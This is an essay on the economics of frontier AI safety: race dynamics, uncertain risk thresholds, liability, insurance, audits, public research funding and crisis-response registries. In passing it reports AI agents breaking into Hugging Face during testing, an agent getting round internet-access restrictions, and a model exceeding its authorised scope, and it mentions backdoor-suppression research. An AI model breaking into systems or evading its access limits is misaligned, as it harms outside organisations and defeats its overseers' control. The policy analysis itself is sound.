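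Suppose, for instance, that developing at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that the safety threshold rises at half the top speed. Profits then grow by about 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both develop only as fast as the threshold rises. If the risk beyond the threshold is constant and below 10% a year, racing is worth more to each firm than keeping to the threshold, so both race. If the risk is above 20%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable. Between 10% and 20%, both firms would prefer that they both keep to the threshold, but either outcome is stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

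Neither firm would slow down when faced with a 9% yearly risk of a disaster that might kill a great many people, which is alarming from the public's point of view. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered the losses to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can cheat for as long as it keeps the model internal. With the same growth figures and profits discounted at 30% a year, firms can keep pacing with a delay before release of up to about three years if the disaster risk is 15%, but only about six months if it is 11%. In this version of the model, a system poses no danger until its release, which is too optimistic, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

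### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the safety threshold lies. Real developers don't, and laboratory experiments suggest that this matters. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on games modelled on climate negotiations, a kind of experiment associated with the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. Players contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. According to Mengesha, cooperation collapses when players are uncertain where the threshold lies or what crossing it would do, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

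A simplified game shows how uncertainty about the threshold can have this effect. Ten players each lose 50 tokens if their total contribution falls short of a threshold. If they know that the threshold is 100, each can give 10, and anyone who gives less saves at most 10 tokens and loses 50. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, one more token reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 5 tokens to the group but only 0.5 to the player who gives the token, so the players stop giving.

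Cooperation can survive if the uncertainty is small enough. If the threshold lies between 90 and 110, for example, each token reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to the giver.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Carlsson, Ek and Lange found that uncertainty did serious harm only under the weakest-link rule, which is the rule that best fits misuse.

### What developers did in 2026

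Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version of the company's safety policy dropped that pledge in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes an earlier Anthropic proposal with similar logic, in which a developer could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

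The race models fit this change best, because a company without a lead has the most to lose by pausing alone. The voluntary-contribution model fits it badly, since a careless rival should leave Anthropic's safety work unchanged or make it more valuable. The weakest-link rule fits better, because one company's restraint achieves less if a rival's model is already dangerous. The change also gave up a possible advantage. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. A pledge that lapses when rivals catch up gives them less reason to slow down.

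In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to do the same.

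This matches Cornes and Sandler's account of complements, in which one developer's contribution makes another's more attractive. It also fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm will slow down if it expects its rival to do so. Inside evaluators could help reveal a hidden race earlier, if rivals or the public learn what they find. But a developer sacrifices much less by promising access than by giving up a lead, and it's too early to treat the pledges as evidence that anyone has slowed down.

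OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

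A simple race model would not predict this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down alone, but only if it sees a very large risk to its own profits. Private benefit seems a more likely explanation. OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations, so the company was clearly to blame, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product for paying customers. As with the Volkswagen brakes, fixing the fault protects both the user and everyone nearby. The people involved may also have wanted to avoid hurting anyone. Askell and colleagues stress that treating companies as pure profit-seekers is a worst-case assumption, since many employees care about what their systems do.

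Three episodes at two companies suggest that developers hold back more readily when a failure is plainly their own. Developers have less reason to act on a criminal's misuse of a chatbot, which is harder to trace to them. The episodes can't settle which model is right.

### How much society should spend

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high. If a life is valued at $10 million, as before, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a person each year, or more than 5% of GDP.

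That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If spending removed only a tenth of it, the limit would be $500 a person each year. How much to spend therefore depends on how much safety work reduces the risk, which is much harder to estimate than the value of a life.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, summarises the results of Jones's full model. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In the main version that counts only people alive today, the figure is above 8%. Leigh argues that markets won't spend this much because companies profit from their own work on capabilities, while most of the gains from safety go to everyone else.

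These figures are about existential risk and are of little use in deciding what to spend on preventing fraud or other everyday misuse. The $30 million refusal upgrade was worth 50 cents a person because it lowered each person's chance of losing $1,000 to a scam by 1 in 2,000. If it had lowered the same 100 million people's chance of dying by that much, it would have been worth $5,000 a person, or $500 billion in total.

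## Who should pay for safety, and by what means

People who agree on how much to spend on safety can still disagree about who should pay. The public should arguably pay if a safe model is a benefit that its developer supplies to the public, as it does for street lighting. But if an unsafe model is a harm that its developer inflicts on strangers, the developer should pay, as a factory should for its smoke. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and Chan and colleagues use both, calling safety a public good and adding that harms are often negative externalities.

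### One filter and two bills

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people can bargain at no cost and know who has which rights, they will agree on the same efficient amount of prevention no matter who has to pay for it.

In the fraud filter example, a developer left to itself stops after four weeks of work, but stopping after 24 weeks would be best for everyone. The extra 20 weeks cost $200,000 and save the developer about $68,000, so it would need at least $132,000 more to do them. Suppose fraud would cost a million outsiders $1 million in total with no filter. After 24 weeks of work, about $245,000 of that loss would remain.

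| | Developer owes outsiders nothing | Developer must pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of work | 24 | 24 |
| Pays $132,000 for the extra weeks | Outsiders | Developer |
| Bears the remaining $245,000 of fraud | Outsiders | Developer |

A developer that doesn't have to compensate victims will do the extra weeks of work if the outsiders pay it 13 cents each, which is worthwhile for them because the work saves them 34 cents each. A developer that does have to compensate victims will do the same work because stopping sooner would cost it more in damages than it saved in wages. Both arrangements produce the same filter, but switching from one to the other shifts $377,000 between the developer and the outsiders.

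Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly. Nobody will collect 13 cents from each of a million people, so without a law or a tax, the developer that owes nothing stops at week 4.

The choice of payer also affects which models stay on the market. Suppose this model earns its developer $300,000 after the first four weeks of filter work. If the developer had to pay the $377,000, it would withdraw the model, which is right if customers would be just as happy with another product. If taxpayers funded the filter instead, the model would stay on sale and the outsiders would keep losing $245,000.

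In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a scam, that is the scammer, who can avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the scam. But the scammer is anonymous, probably abroad, and may have spent the money. A court or legislature therefore has to look for the next cheapest avoider among the parties it can reach, such as the developer, the messaging service, the bank and the victim.

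Suppose a stricter filter costs the developer $50,000, delaying suspicious transfers costs a bank $200,000, and either would prevent $1 million of fraud. The developer is then the cheapest avoider, because it can prevent the same harm for less. But if most scammers switch to a model without the filter, the filter may prevent only $200,000 of fraud. Each dollar of fraud prevented then costs the developer 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for the bank. The cheapest avoider can therefore change as unguarded models improve, and a law that makes the developer responsible may be out of date a year later.

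The test is easier to apply when no one has misused the model. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could presumably have contained them for much less than it would have cost every possible target to keep them out.

### Does the phrase let developers off?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good risks "diluting this focused accountability", meaning the responsibility of leading developers and the states that host them. A good that benefits everyone sounds like something everyone should help pay for, which makes it harder to tell a handful of companies that they must act.

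In climate policy, critics objected to treaties that held all countries equally responsible for a problem that some had caused much more than others, and the United Nations climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A country with no frontier developer could reasonably object on the same grounds to paying for the safety of American and Chinese models. Blomquist and colleagues also fear that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to share the results while they bear the costs.

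Calling safety a public good describes who benefits from it and leaves open who should pay for it. Clean air is a public good, and governments still fine people who pollute it. The term does carry some political risk, because a company that wants a subsidy for making its own product safe can use it to argue for one.

Some inputs to safety are public goods even if developers are fully liable for the harm their models do. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would reduce one developer's expected damages by $40 million and those of four rivals by $30 million each, for a total of $160 million. No developer would fund the project alone, because it would spend $100 million to save at most $40 million, and it isn't liable for the harm its rivals' models do. Basic research therefore needs joint or public funding however strict the law is.

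Each remedy has to match the part of safety it is meant to improve. The table also gives the aggregation rule (sum, weakest link or best shot) that each remedy suits best. The last column shows who pays first, because firms can then pass their costs on to customers through higher prices.

| Remedy | What it mainly improves | Aggregation rule | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Model behaviour | Sum | Developer or deployer |
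| Shared residual liability | Risk of catastrophe | Weakest link | Leading developers together |
| Compulsory insurance | Risk of catastrophe, applied research | Weakest link, best shot | Insured developers |
| Minimum standards and audits | Safeguards, model behaviour | Weakest link | Developer or deployer |
| Public research and testing | Safety knowledge | Best shot | Taxpayers |
| Open safety data | Safety knowledge | Sum | Developers, through royalties |
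| Information-sharing clubs | Knowledge of threats | Weakest link among members | Members |
| Registry of crisis plans | Response to failures | Weakest link | Organisations that file plans, taxpayers |

### Liability, alone and shared

Liability works best when the harm is traceable and large enough to sue over. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline had deployed the chatbot and could easily have checked what it told people about the airline's own fares.

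*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article by Cristian Trout, points out that developers gain a competitive edge by reducing invented answers, because unreliable models put customers off. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such edge. Trout also notes that the law of damages struggles with harms that are diffuse or lack a clear chain of causes. Much everyday misuse causes harms like these. For example, even a fraud victim who identified the model would have to prove that a better safeguard would have stopped the fraudulent messages.

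Whether a developer pays for harm also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless, and in practice courts often compare its conduct with what is usual in the industry, so a developer that does no worse than its careless rivals may owe nothing. Strict liability solves this problem for accidents by making a firm pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. It can be hard to justify for misuse, because the developer would also pay for crimes that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented.

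Neither standard can make a company pay more than it owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one firm can't cover the damage from a catastrophe, the other leading AI firms should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system of state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers cover the claims of one that has failed.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion causes $50 billion of damage. Ordinarily, victims would not be compensated for the remaining $40 billion. Under the proposal, the other firms pay that amount in proportion to how risky each is. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first owes $16 billion.

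This gives firms a reason to watch each other. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and inspections costing $60 million a year would halve that chance, the firm with the 40% share would save an expected $80 million a year. It would pay for the inspections even if nobody else contributed. If the four shares were equal, each firm would save only $50 million, so they would have to agree to split the cost. Friedman expects firms to make agreements on audits and on sharing tools that keep AI systems under control, and suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

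A firm that knows its rivals will pay may become careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest solution is for the rivals to pay nothing until the firm at fault has run out of money. He is not sure this is best, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could end up under a less scrupulous owner. The rivals could instead lend the firm the money.

The formula for the shares seems the weakest part. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue. None of these falls when a developer improves its filters, so the formula would reward firms for being small rather than careful.

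The scheme also could not cover the largest losses. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than the AI industry could pay. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found AI firms liable. His article proposes the scheme but does not test it on AI firms.

### Insurance that pays for research

Insurance also creates moral hazard, but insurers can push back. They can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts do more good than the moral hazard does harm. (He works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.)

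Trout argues that a government would in effect force developers into a joint venture on safety research if it made them all join one mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual would save $160 million in claims by funding the $100 million research project that no single developer would fund. If each of the five developers had a different insurer, none of the insurers would save enough to justify funding the project.

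This depends on the design of the law. Trout recommends covering only a few frontier developers and only specified catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. The developers couldn't use "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a large developer that insures itself has no outsider checking its work. If they failed to set up a mutual insurer, the government could make ordinary insurers cover them jointly at a higher price.

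Such pressure is probably necessary. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

The main evidence comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, although he partly credits a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

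Nuclear operators already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, so insurance alone didn't prevent it. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, until other plant owners pressed them to settle. Firms that share a reputation or a liability have a common interest in preventing safety problems, but also in keeping quiet about them.

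Trout expects an AI mutual to fund research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and on testing for dangerous capabilities, because this work could reduce claims on existing products. The mutual would have no reason to pay for research on entirely new ways of building AI, so he also considers public grants essential.

The limit on cover also reduces what the mutual gains from research that lowers risk. Suppose research would halve a 1% yearly risk of a $50 billion disaster. That is worth $250 million a year to society, but only $10 million a year to a mutual that would never pay out more than $2 billion. Trout expects a high limit to do little damage, because beyond some point more exposure would hardly make firms more careful. That may be true of day-to-day precautions, but a research budget can easily grow with the savings the research brings.

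AI risks are also hard to price. Insurers have coped quite well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely. The NotPetya computer attack caused $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet cyber insurance claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. But insurers failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and the lengthy Covid lockdowns, and they could easily fail to foresee a new kind of AI disaster too.

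Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups already insure businesses against failures of AI products. These policies cover small and medium-sized accidents. Trout thought it was too early to tell whether the policies had made anyone more careful.

### Minimum standards and audits

Under the weakest-link rule, where overall safety depends on the least careful developer, a binding minimum standard is the most direct remedy because it forces that developer to improve. But a weak standard that applies only to deployers may backfire by leading developers to do less.

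A bigger difficulty is that rules differ between countries. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. They compare the weakest-link problem to disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak can start anywhere. With open-weight models, strict rules can fail even if no developer moves, because a scammer in a country with such rules can download a model from a country without any.

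California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Neither law sets the number of attacks a safeguard has to withstand.

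California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for companies above the law's $500 million threshold. The European fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If skipping a safety test saves a company $5 million, the Californian fine for one violation won't deter it, though bad publicity might.

The effects of these laws are hard to isolate, because the main companies they cover were already testing their models and publishing safety policies. The California law may be more useful as a source of information, since courts, insurers and customers all need to know what went wrong.

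Audits have a related weakness, because auditors can enforce only what they can measure. Mengesha cites research finding that even sophisticated tests of a model's capabilities fail to capture real-world risk, particularly when attackers adapt. A model could pass every test in an audit and still be easy to misuse.

### Public money for research and testing

The case for public funding is clearest for safety knowledge, because a published method is a public good no matter who discovers it. Where the best-shot rule applies, Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems and making sure the solutions can spread worldwide.

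Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. This is weak evidence, because experts seldom say their field gets too much attention. A more informative result is that fewer people answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, though the share who wanted more priority stayed the same. Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected.

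Public money can be wasted on work that companies would have done anyway. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, and Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", or describing advances in capabilities as safety work. They list some areas that are easier to separate from capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols and procedures for responding to incidents. Funders could give these areas priority, but that wouldn't avoid the problem entirely, because Blomquist and colleagues also list research that needs advanced AI, such as work on keeping very capable systems under control.

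Government testing has led to some repairs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and fixing them protected every user of the product, which publishing a paper does not guarantee.

Outside researchers also need models to study. *Position*, by four researchers at the company Martian, proposes requiring each frontier developer to release a small "analog" of its model, trained on the same data but with only 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The paper gives some evidence that findings carry over to larger models. In one experiment, researchers worked out how to suppress a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, then transferred the fix to models three to six times larger, though still tiny by frontier standards. The fix cut the backdoor's success rate in the larger models from nearly 100% to under 5%.

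The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. This estimate looks low. By the usual rule of thumb, the 5,700 hours of chip time budgeted for training would cover about 170 billion tokens, but Chan and colleagues note that training sets can contain trillions. Training on 10 trillion tokens at the same hourly price would cost around $4 million. The developer would still pay only about 4% of the cost of its main model for something any researcher could use, but this is not the trivial expense the paper describes.

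### Safety data that anyone can use

Chan and colleagues' public data trust could combine the two ways of paying if developers' royalties for ordinary training data helped fund the open safety data. Developers would then pay for a public good, and those with the most revenue would pay the most. For instance, a royalty of 0.5% on a developer's revenue of $10 billion would raise $50 million a year.

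Canada set a precedent by putting a levy on blank recording media and distributing the money to musicians. Language models are harder to tax than blank CDs. The trust would have to verify that developers used only its data, and Chan and colleagues propose a method for this but say it is unclear whether it can work. The trust would also lose bargaining power if developers could train on text written by models. Constitutional AI already replaces some human rankings with model-generated ones.

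A government could already fund the safety data from taxes without any of those mechanisms, though the public would then pay for it instead of developers.

Open data suits some kinds of safety better than others. More examples of good medical answers can help every developer, and contributions from different sources can be combined. But a filter against biological weapons has to learn from examples of dangerous requests, and a public collection of those would also help attackers. Chan and colleagues made the proposal in 2023 but reported no trial of it.

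### Warnings shared inside a club

Some knowledge, such as a new jailbreak that nobody has fixed, is useful to other developers but too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers exchange such knowledge. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Information about model weaknesses is a club good when developers share it only within a group. Reporting a weakness helps a developer's rivals and embarrasses the developer, so each member would rather receive reports than make them. The group can discourage this by expelling members who never contribute, which would not be possible if the reports were published for anyone to read.

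But the developers outside the club may need the warning most. Suppose six companies repair a flaw and a seventh, with an equally capable model, never hears of it. A scammer can then use the seventh company's model. Stricter membership rules therefore reduce free-riding but worsen the weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing principles without the sensitive details, which could give outsiders some of the benefit.

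Forum members share information in confidence, so outsiders can hardly judge how well the Forum works. In the clearest case in 2026 of one developer acting on another's warning, Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in. This didn't depend on membership in any group, because OpenAI had made its disclosure in public.

### Plans for when prevention fails

All these remedies are mainly meant to prevent harm. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* is about what happens after harm occurs. He calls robustness a public good, but he means the ability of policies and institutions to keep working when their assumptions fail, not a model's robustness to misuse. A country could guard its models well and still have no plan for what to do if one were stolen.

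Suppose a thief copies a model from a cloud provider. The developer expects the provider to shut down any machine that runs the copy. The provider is waiting for the developer to confirm the theft, and a power company that the thief might attack hasn't heard about it. If all three must act correctly and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the response succeeds 73% of the time. If knowing the others' plans raised each one's chance to 97%, the response would succeed 91% of the time.

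Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. In response, developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the organisations involved would see the responses.

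Everyone would benefit from a well-run response, but the cost falls on whoever has to slow down or keep staff on standby. Mengesha therefore wants to reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to be large, because a developer that would lose $50 million in sales by withdrawing a model won't withdraw it to save a $20 million bond.

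Mengesha draws on precedents in other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. But he notes that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations has lagged behind their formal commitments, and he takes this as a reason to start early.

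Mengesha reports no trial of the registry and acknowledges that it could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Companies could also lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Regular exercises would expose some of the empty plans. The smallest version that he thinks would be useful includes these exercises, a set of scenarios, a reviewing body and some organisations willing to take part. He suggests starting within one country or between two allies, since a global agreement is unlikely to come in time.
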